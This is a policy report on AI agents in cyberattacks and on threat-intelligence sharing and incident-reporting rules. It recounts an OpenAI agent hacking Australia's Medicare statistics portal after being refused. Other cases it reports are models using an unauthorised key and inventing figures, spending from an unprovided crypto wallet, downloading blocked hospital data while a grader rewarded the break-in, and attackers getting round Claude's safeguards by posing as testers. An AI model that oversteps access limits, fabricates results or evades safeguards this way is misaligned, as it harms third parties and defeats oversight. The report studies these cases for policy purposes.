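Security firms can compare attacks on many clients, and they sometimes find an attacker's own server. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one that its owner had left open to the internet. It contained written instructions for AI agents and, soon afterwards, a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Such a discovery can reveal the AI's role without help from the AI's developer, but it depends on the attacker making a mistake.

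Firms can also look for signs of AI in the code. Google was highly confident that criminals had used a model to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw, although it didn't think the model was Gemini. The script had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. A more careful criminal could have removed these. Even when such signs show that AI wrote the code, they don't show whether it chose the victim or directed the attack.

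Companies with different evidence can also reach different conclusions. In September 2026 Google wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. That month Anthropic described agents that had scouted, broken into and robbed several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. Part of the difference lies in what counts as fully autonomous, since humans still picked the targets in Anthropic's cases. But Anthropic could also see the agents at work, while Google often had to reconstruct an attack afterwards. By November Google had found a system that analysed and exploited flaws without a human in the loop, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

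Intelligence agencies may be able to intercept an attacker's messages or break into the attacker's computers, so they have the best chance of learning who ordered an operation, sometimes before it begins. They are also the least likely to publish what they know, because doing so could reveal how they learned it.

Criminal cases make some of this knowledge public, often late. Lee (2026) recounts in *Dark models* that on 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a Chinese contractor group active since May 2018. The department named the company behind the group and listed China's security ministry and armed forces among the company's clients. None of the commercial observers could easily have established that. The case doesn't show how long American investigators had known about the group.

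### Open-weight models

When an attacker runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the developer receives no logs and has no account to ban. The developer can't recall the copy or install a better safeguard, and the attacker can retrain the model to refuse less. Google suspects UNC6508 of running such a model at its victims' expense in their own clouds, where detection depends largely on the victims.

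The most widely quoted evidence that hackers use AI this way on a large scale comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. Bloomberg reported its findings on 24 August 2026, and NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reproduces the article. TeamT5 said it had obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used AI for tasks from scouting to developing attack code. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits security flaws, and another used it to collect 1,000 network addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. Charles Li, the firm's chief analyst, said hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was fairly powerful and had few safeguards against hacking.

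The logs are good evidence that these groups used AI, but weaker evidence for the claim that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting it. The article gives no totals or dates for the comparison, and no definition of an attack. The groups might also have hired more people or received new orders in that time. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, and the article leaves out how the firm obtained the files. As a Taiwanese firm, TeamT5 is well placed to watch Chinese hackers, but it would see less of those who attack other countries.

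The article also doesn't specify whether the hackers downloaded DeepSeek's models or used its online service, and the difference matters for the talks. It gives low running costs and easy customisation as reasons for their choice, which suggests downloaded copies. But any hackers who used the online service would have left records with DeepSeek, and China's government could ask the company to search those records. Lee argues that Chinese developers don't report criminal misuse of their products. If so, some of what looks like a gap in monitoring open-weight models may be a lack of reporting. An agreement could change that for the online service, but not for downloaded copies, because their logs never reach the developer.

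The problem extends beyond TeamT5's sources. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed a DeepSeek-based agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent found targets, obtained attack tools and launched attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from break-ins the hacker carried out by hand. In July up to eight agents attacked Taiwanese government systems over four days, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model the agents used, so nobody knows which developer to ask about it.

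Cost limits the gap for now, though prices may fall. TeamT5 had recorded no attack using Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model from Moonshot AI, and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. An attacker who rents the necessary chips leaves a customer record with a cloud company, although stolen cloud accounts weaken that safeguard. Some hackers still prefer American models. TeamT5 found a group using Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network, after the group's operators had posed as engineers testing the defences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers often combine models. A developer may therefore catch one part of an operation that otherwise runs on downloaded software.

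### The privacy objection

A developer has to scan everyone's conversations to find a few attackers, and people discuss their illnesses, legal disputes and employers with chatbots. In the invented example, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.2 million people a week. Conversations stored for later investigation can also leak. Anthropic keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

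One reply is that software does the scanning and employees read very little. That is reassuring only if further checks remove most false alarms before a person opens the conversation. Developers can also delete records after a fixed period and limit which staff may search them. People who object to any scanning can run an open-weight model themselves. A hospital may have good reasons to do this, so not every unmonitored model should be treated as suspicious.

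These replies work fairly well for a developer that scans its own service to enforce its own rules. They work much less well once a government can read the results, and the law restricts what developers may hand over. The replies are weaker still if the government is foreign. OpenAI linked the campaign against Japan's prime minister to a wider Chinese effort to silence critics at home and abroad, and the people running such an effort would find a list of suspicious ChatGPT users very useful.

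### Joint or separate monitoring

Under joint monitoring, officials from both countries would see the same data as it came in. For example, a shared team might read alerts from both OpenAI and DeepSeek. Neither government could realistically accept this, because the data would expose each country's spies and its companies' business secrets. Most of the raw alerts would also concern innocent people.

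Under separate monitoring, each country watches its own developers and networks and shares only the results it has checked. Both governments could probably accept this for attacks that no state ordered. It would also combine evidence that neither has alone. Anthropic, for instance, blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so it sees Chinese users mainly when they evade the ban, whereas DeepSeek can observe its own users directly. The proposal that developers police themselves is closer to this arrangement, although it is described as cooperation in monitoring.

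The drawback is that each side decides what the other learns. China or the United States could leave out a state operation, and the other could not tell whether something had been withheld or nothing had been found. If Lee is right about Chinese developers, Beijing would also have to persuade them to start reporting misuse before it had much to exchange.

Runaway agents are an easier case, because their developer has little reason to want the attack to continue. After Hugging Face cut off the intruders, OpenAI needed a week to connect them to its own systems. A victim could shorten this delay by sending the major developers the time of the attack and the network addresses involved. The developers could then search their own logs without showing them to a foreign official.

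## Threat intelligence and how developers pass it to their own governments

Threat intelligence is information about an attacker that helps others detect or stop an attack. Simple examples are the attack times and network addresses that a victim might send to developers. Threat intelligence can also cover who the attackers are, what tools and methods they use, and whom they target. The US proposal to China assumes that developers would pass on what they learn about attackers. They already share this information with their own governments through several overlapping routes.

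### From a network address to a motive

Some layers of threat intelligence are much harder for an attacker to change than others. Suppose a developer bans a user whose agent was breaking into companies that process hospital bills. The developer's record of the case might look like this invented example.

| Layer | Entry in the record | How soon the attacker can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Network address 203.0.113.24; an account called "billing-audit-7"; the fingerprint of one program | Minutes |
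| Tools | A common open-source scanner; a small program that copies billing databases | Hours or days |
| Habits | Tells the AI that the work is an authorised audit; logs in with bought passwords on Friday evenings | Weeks, if the attacker realises that defenders have noticed |
| Targets | Four billing companies in two countries, all with the same remote-login software | Months, because new victims take preparation |
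| Aims and identity | Extortion, judging by a draft ransom note; probably two people, no sign of a state (low confidence) | Rarely changes |

Indicators are the easiest threat intelligence to use, because security software can check millions of connections against a list of addresses. They are also the first to go out of date. An analyst has to interpret an attacker's habits, but these may still reveal the attacker after every address has changed. A good record also states how sure the developer is of each entry and who may see it. Otherwise, as the record passes between agencies, one of them may read a low-confidence guess about identity as an accusation.

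AI makes the lower layers less useful because an agent can rewrite a program for each victim, giving every copy a new fingerprint. AI also makes attackers' habits harder to interpret. When the model chooses the steps, two unrelated gangs using the same agent may behave alike, and an analyst could mistake them for one group. The prompts in the developer's logs may help analysts tell the gangs apart.

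### Four kinds of information that look similar

Diplomats and companies often talk about "information sharing" without specifying the information. At least four other kinds could come up in the same meeting.

| Kind | What it contains | Who usually has it first | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | An attacker's traces, tools, habits and aims | Developers, victims, security firms, intelligence agencies | Other possible victims |
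| Incident report | What went wrong in the reporter's own system, and the harm | The company that ran the system | Regulators and the people harmed |
| Software flaw report | A weakness in a program and how to trigger it | Whoever found it, increasingly with AI | The program's maker and users |
| Capability evaluation | What a model can do under test | The developer or a government tester | Governments and defenders preparing for attacks |
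| Safety research | Methods for controlling or monitoring models | Developers and universities | Other developers |

The hospital case could produce all five. The developer might discover a flaw in the remote-login software, test whether its next model could exploit that flaw without help, and publish a better way to detect false claims of an audit. If the agent had also attacked a fifth company that the user never named, the developer would have an incident to report.

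The risks of sharing also differ by type of information. A stranger who obtains the attacker's network address can do little harm with it, but one who obtains a flaw report can use it to attack systems until the maker issues a fix. An evaluation may reveal commercial secrets. A government could therefore reasonably agree to exchange indicators with a rival but refuse to exchange flaw reports.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In its scheme, companies share information continuously and in both directions, whereas an incident report goes one way, to an authority, after a defined event. The Forum warns against letting information sharing trigger incident reporting. A developer that has to file a formal report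 with a regulator because it mentioned a worrying case to its peers will probably mention less next time.

### The American routes

The simplest route is for the developer to contact an agency directly. The main agencies are the FBI, which investigates, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend themselves. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition for the security of industrial equipment, said in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) that reports from companies let the government recognise large campaigns, and let CISA and the FBI warn others before the attacker reaches them.

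The agencies need such reports because they may not see the attack themselves. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that Anthropic's internal monitoring detected the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Anthropic has since promised to give federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

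Developers also share threat intelligence with one another. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part in the pilot. Recipients may use the material only for nine listed purposes, all connected with safety or security, such as improving detection or planning for incidents, and not to improve their products in general.

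The agreement defines "threats" as attempts to break into a frontier model or manipulate it. The spies who got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers would count. A criminal whose ordinary-looking requests never triggered a safeguard might not, even if he used the results to rob a hospital. Members could perhaps report him under dangerous capabilities, but the agreement focuses more on protecting models than on protecting the people attackers use them against.

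According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum reports concrete improvements but doesn't say how many exchanges took place or give an example of an attack that an exchange stopped, so outsiders can't judge the results. Its director, Meserole (2026), confirmed in June testimony that the information-sharing channel is private and includes threat intelligence. In May the Forum was still exploring how to include governments and other developers. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese company was among the participants.

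CISA (2025) published a playbook for AI security in January 2025, written with companies and foreign partners. It explains how AI developers and organisations that use AI can voluntarily report what they find, and how the agency works with them. The playbook's usefulness depends on CISA's standing, which has since become less certain. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that public discussion of the new task force had left the agency out. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure.

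American banks, utilities and other industries have long run information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where members pool warnings about attacks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which Cybersecurity Dive said would be set up by the Department of Homeland Security, the White House cyber office and the Commerce Department's testing centre. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it, and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that he had no completion date.

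IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using the existing centres instead of a new one. IT-ISAC is one of those centres and would lose some of its role to a new one, but the argument has merit. A hospital needs to know that an attacker is targeting hospitals, whether or not AI chose the steps of the attack, and its own industry's centre already has its contact details. A specialist centre would make more sense for evidence that only developers can interpret, such as the ways attackers disguise their requests to a model.

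The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has a security centre for AI and could compare a developer's indicators with what it knows about foreign hackers. But its director also commands the military's cyber forces, which might want to use an attack method that a developer reports. American developers may accept that, but Chinese officials would have good reason not to want their companies' information to end up at the NSA.

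### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on AI and cyber security that Trump signed on 2 June, sets out two new channels between developers and the government. One is for software flaws and the other is for the models themselves, and neither is mainly for threat intelligence.

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. AI tools now find so many flaws, often the same ones, that the people who handle the reports can't keep up. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and how valid reports then become cases in the system CISA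 already uses to connect the people who find flaws with software makers. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Bessent heads both the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, and the American side of the dialogue with China, although information about flaws is what he could least easily offer Beijing.

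For the second channel, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting others, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it does, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose which partners get it early. The idea is that banks or utilities might use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.

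No developer has to take part, and the order forbids using these provisions as the basis for any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The length of the access period was disputed. According to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, a draft that Trump rejected in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argued that the order builds significant institutions even though taking part is voluntary. That is a reasonable reading, since a later president or Congress could make the existing review compulsory.

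The government's most experienced testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models. Yet the order doesn't mention CAISI, which leaves it with a surprisingly small formal role. The order does require consultation with Commerce through NIST's director, but that requirement was added late in drafting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the new assessments to build on CAISI's existing work.

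In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented the order. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts both episodes and calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier models best have little power over them. CAISI has since changed its name to CAISSI, to match Trump's preference for "super intelligence". Its agreements with developers remain voluntary.

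The White House finished the review framework by early August and kept it secret. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish results or disclose who took part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes the common complaint that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but argues that the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of what attackers and defenders will soon be able to do, which it has good reason to keep private. That justifies keeping the benchmark secret, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know which developers skipped the review.

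The NSA can learn from an evaluation that a model is capable of breaking into a power company, but it needs threat intelligence to learn that somebody is trying it. The order contains no specific arrangement for handing over threat intelligence, so a developer that discovers a new group of spies has much the same options as before, starting with a call to the FBI.

### What American law protects

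A developer that shares threat intelligence faces three legal risks: users might sue over their privacy, cooperation between competitors might look like collusion, and a regulator might use the information against the developer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces all three. Lawyers call it "CISA 2015", but "the 2015 Act" avoids confusion with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

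The law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections. The Act doesn't require anyone to share threat information, but it shields companies from liability for sharing it under the Act's rules and for monitoring their own systems. It also exempts such sharing between companies from antitrust law. Companies keep trade secret protection for what they share, and journalists and competitors can't obtain it through freedom of information requests. Federal agencies may generally use the information only for cyber security.

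Privacy is the hardest of the three for developers because their evidence consists largely of conversations. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily disclosing their contents. Exceptions include disclosures to protect the company's own property or in an emergency that threatens someone's life. It is debatable how far this law covers conversations with a chatbot. But the 2015 Act authorises companies to share threat indicators "notwithstanding" other laws, and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes this clause as critical to companies' confidence.

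Before sharing under this permission, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. In the hospital case, the developer could send the attacker's address, the program's fingerprint and a description of the false audit story. It couldn't simply send the whole account history, particularly if the attacker had stolen the account and the history included the real owner's questions about his divorce. Investigators would normally need a warrant to get the full history.

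Antitrust law forbids competitors to coordinate on matters such as prices or release dates, and a meeting of the largest AI developers gives them an opportunity to do so. The 2015 Act's exemption covers technical warnings about attacks. It probably doesn't cover some other exchanges under the Forum's agreement, such as discussions of how capable an unreleased model is, so the Forum has its own antitrust safeguards. The risk for ordinary threat intelligence is small, and the two federal antitrust agencies stated in 2014 that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

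As of 5 December 2026, the Act is due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and its protections lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. Congress restored them until 30 January 2026, let them lapse again for a few days, and then extended them to the end of September, with retroactive effect. The current extension came with a stopgap budget. Federal News Network reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech.

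The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep the renewal provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate's version of the bill had been stalled since July. Congress may pass another stopgap funding bill first. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reported on 5 December that Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman, expected temporary funding to continue into March. There is no guarantee that the next stopgap will extend the Act, as the last one did.

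### Europe and China

European and Chinese law both require companies to report some software flaws. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, both to a national response team and to the EU's cyber security agency. For threat intelligence in general, EU law mostly encourages companies to set up voluntary exchanges, much as American law does.

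China's rule is broader. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own hardware or software has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anybody has exploited it. The company must also fix the flaw. Neither the company nor independent researchers may give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry learned of the flaw later and suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months.

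Two days is often too short to fix a flaw, so the Chinese state may know about many flaws while hackers can still exploit them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but the hackers might also have become more skilled. A Chinese official could respond that American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, and that the NSA helps with Gold Eagle. The important difference is that an American company can decline to take part.

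The Chinese rule requires DeepSeek to report flaws in its own software, but not threat intelligence about hackers who use its model to exploit flaws in someone else's. Other laws oblige Chinese companies to help the police and the intelligence services on request, so officials can probably get such information if they know to ask for it.

### Is voluntary sharing enough?

The Trump administration relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. The case for this approach has four premises: developers have their own reasons to share, recipients can use the information, the law protects those who share, and a legal duty to share would produce worse information.

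Developers have an interest in exposing hackers, because the same groups attack several companies' models and a developer that ignores them risks a scandal. Critics answer that companies choose what to disclose, and that a developer looks vigilant when it catches foreign spies but careless if it admits that a criminal used its model unnoticed for months. The record on developers' own runaway agents supports the critics. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that OpenAI and others often disclosed such cases weeks or months later, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that those cases were the companies' own failures, for which some governments already require reports, and that Anthropic published the 2025 campaign even though it had got past the company's safeguards. The claim that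 developers have an interest in disclosure therefore holds fairly well for outside attackers, but less well the more a case embarrasses the developer.

The agencies that receive these reports have a mixed record. The law firm Wiley Rein credits the 2015 Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI contained the intruders at home and shared what they had learned with 80 other countries. This is good evidence that voluntary sharing can work, although the firm favours renewing the Act and doesn't show how much weaker the response would have been without it. Companies also complain that they send reports to agencies and hear little back. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators passing through CISA's automated exchange had fallen by more than 90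 per cent in two years, partly because a major federal contributor had stopped using it. An agency can't always explain that a company's tip matched an intercepted message, but it could still tell the company whether the indicator was useful. Forcing companies to send more reports wouldn't solve this problem, and might overwhelm the staff who should be answering them.

The weakest premise at present is that the law protects companies that share. A company's lawyers can't rely on an Act that has lapsed twice in little over a year and may lapse again next week. Retroactive renewal helps companies that shared during a lapse, but cautious ones will have waited. The government evidently worries about this too. On 12 November the White House task force discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Industry groups have also told Congress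 that the administration believes Gold Eagle depends on the Act. Supporters of voluntary sharing can fairly answer that these are reasons to make the Act permanent, not to make sharing compulsory.

The case against a legal duty comes mostly from the Forum, whose members would have to comply with it. It argues that broad definitions produce too many trivial reports and that short deadlines produce unreliable ones. Threat intelligence is especially prone to both problems, because most suspicious accounts turn out to be innocent and attribution takes time. A company facing a fine might also report every flagged user, which would seriously harm privacy. The Forum's objections don't really apply to a much narrower duty. Congress could require a developer to notify CISA once its own investigators have confirmed an intrusion into a third party's network. The developer would already have investigated,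 and few innocent users would be affected.

Voluntary sharing is probably enough for most indicators and habits of outside attackers, if Congress renews the Act for long enough for companies to plan around it. A narrow duty to report confirmed intrusions would be a sensible addition, because a single developer that doesn't report one could leave a victim exposed. Without that duty, Bessent can ask OpenAI or Anthropic to join an exchange with China, but he can't assure Beijing that they will report everything they find, because they don't have to report it to Washington either.

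## Incident reports when a developer's own agents do the damage

An incident report is a company's account of harm, or a near miss, that its own system caused. Unlike threat intelligence, it reveals the company's own failure, which may lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The company may also hold the only evidence that anything happened, so it can often expect the incident to stay secret if it doesn't report it.

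Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million, and hiding it would cost $40 million if it came out. A company that cared only about money would report the incident only if the chance of discovery were above 25 per cent. If a government added a $20 million fine for the incident itself, whether or not the company reported it, the two costs would rise to $30 million and $60 million, and the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Heavier penalties for accidents can therefore produce fewer reports. Penalties for concealment, legal protection for companies that report, and outside inspection encourage reporting. The example is simplified, since real companies also worry about their reputation and about employees who talk to journalists, but Australia faced the same trade-off after an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites.

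### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

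Researchers use the portal to look up totals, such as how often doctors provide a service. It doesn't hold individual claims or medical histories. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion. Jose and Thomas (2026) wrote in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

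Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct who knew about the breach and when. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message in a daily inbox check the next afternoon, began verifying it after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

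ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That plausibly explains part of the delay, but the company had an unusually good opportunity to speak sooner. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's Sam Altman in early September, a week before the government received any formal notice.

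The email was also wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of this, but its later public statement, which Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) summarises, lists credentials among the things the model accessed. The investigation may have found more in the meantime. But unless OpenAI corrected the email privately, Services Australia had little reason for more than two weeks to replace its passwords.

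The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He had already told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", and he complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles described the agents' contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to Australian government "websites", in the plural. It had found no evidence that its models reached individual patients' records.

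Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and he promised immediate notice in future. A first notice listing what OpenAI had not yet ruled out would have avoided the credentials error without a month's delay, though the error is a fair argument against reporting too early.

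Australia went 83 days without a warning. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for the first 54 days, and for the other 29 it knew but didn't tell Australia. A reporting deadline normally runs from when the company discovers an incident, so it could have shortened only the second period. OpenAI could have shortened the first only by monitoring its experiments more closely, which it says it now does.

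### The cases OpenAI has published

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents that OpenAI found late. On 16 September, while Services Australia was still dealing with the email, the company announced a framework for disclosing misalignment and published six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, which is defensible because announcing a weakness before the victim has fixed it helps other attackers. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one of the six cases, in which a model looking for earnings figures in a Californian county used somebody's exposed key to an online service without permission, then invented the figures when it still couldn't get them.

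By mid-October the series had grown to 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had usually discovered or disclosed them months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, describes the latest additions. A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. A second model, used to grade the work automatically, marked some of the resulting answers as correct, so the training may have rewarded the break-in.

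OpenAI rated the hospital case "critical" but didn't identify the government in its published report, and it didn't immediately answer when Fortune asked. It may well have told that government privately. But the published series can't serve as a warning system for foreign governments if officials have to guess whether a case involves their country.

OpenAI also decides what enters the series. Any employee can propose a case, but technical staff choose whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company knew about its agents' takeover of the German programmers' website but didn't disclose it, because it didn't consider the episode a security incident and had reported similar behaviour before, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The series is still useful because it contains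 embarrassing detail that no law required OpenAI to publish, and other developers can check their own models for the same faults. But OpenAI's criteria favour cases that teach researchers something new, and a government whose server was hit needs to know even if the method was old.

### What Australia proposes

Albanese had ordered a rapid review of the government's arrangements on the day he announced the breach. In its *Terms of Reference*, his department (PM&C) asked the reviewers to examine what AI companies should have to report, and described the work as part of Australia's efforts towards common global standards for incident reporting. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but kept the findings secret.

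The main recommendation on reporting is that the government "consider" compulsory reporting within a fixed time, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, which is weaker than most headlines suggested. Ministers went further and promised a law. It would require frontier developers to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and adapt as standards change. A new regulator could impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. It has not yet set a deadline for reports or a threshold for the models the law would cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The deadline could follow an existing Australian rule that gives companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion, according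 to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

Another recommendation is to explore protection for developers that report promptly, similar to Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information from a company hit by a cyber attack. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which also covers near misses. In the invented example, such protection would lower the $10 million cost of an honest report. Piper Alderman notes that the ministers' announcement leaves out this protection.

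The review also suggested considering a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Existing hacking offences are hard to apply to these cases because they generally require that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, argued that governments should first try to enforce the laws they have. In OpenAI's case, Australian police had received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The new offence would remove the need to prove intent, but it could also discourage reporting unless prompt reports counted in a company's favour.

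OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome compulsory reporting and conceded that reporting such cases was still voluntary, as ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* notes. Their support is easier to believe than most corporate praise for regulation, because a common rule would stop companies that stay silent about incidents from looking safer than those that report them.

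### The duties that exist now

Several governments already require incident reports. The table gives the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident": mainly death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
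| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the code also lists serious cyber security breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cyber security breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
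| China's measures on reporting cyber security incidents, in force since November 2025 | Incidents on networks in China above set levels of damage | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others | The responsible regulator, the police or the cyberspace administration, depending on the network |

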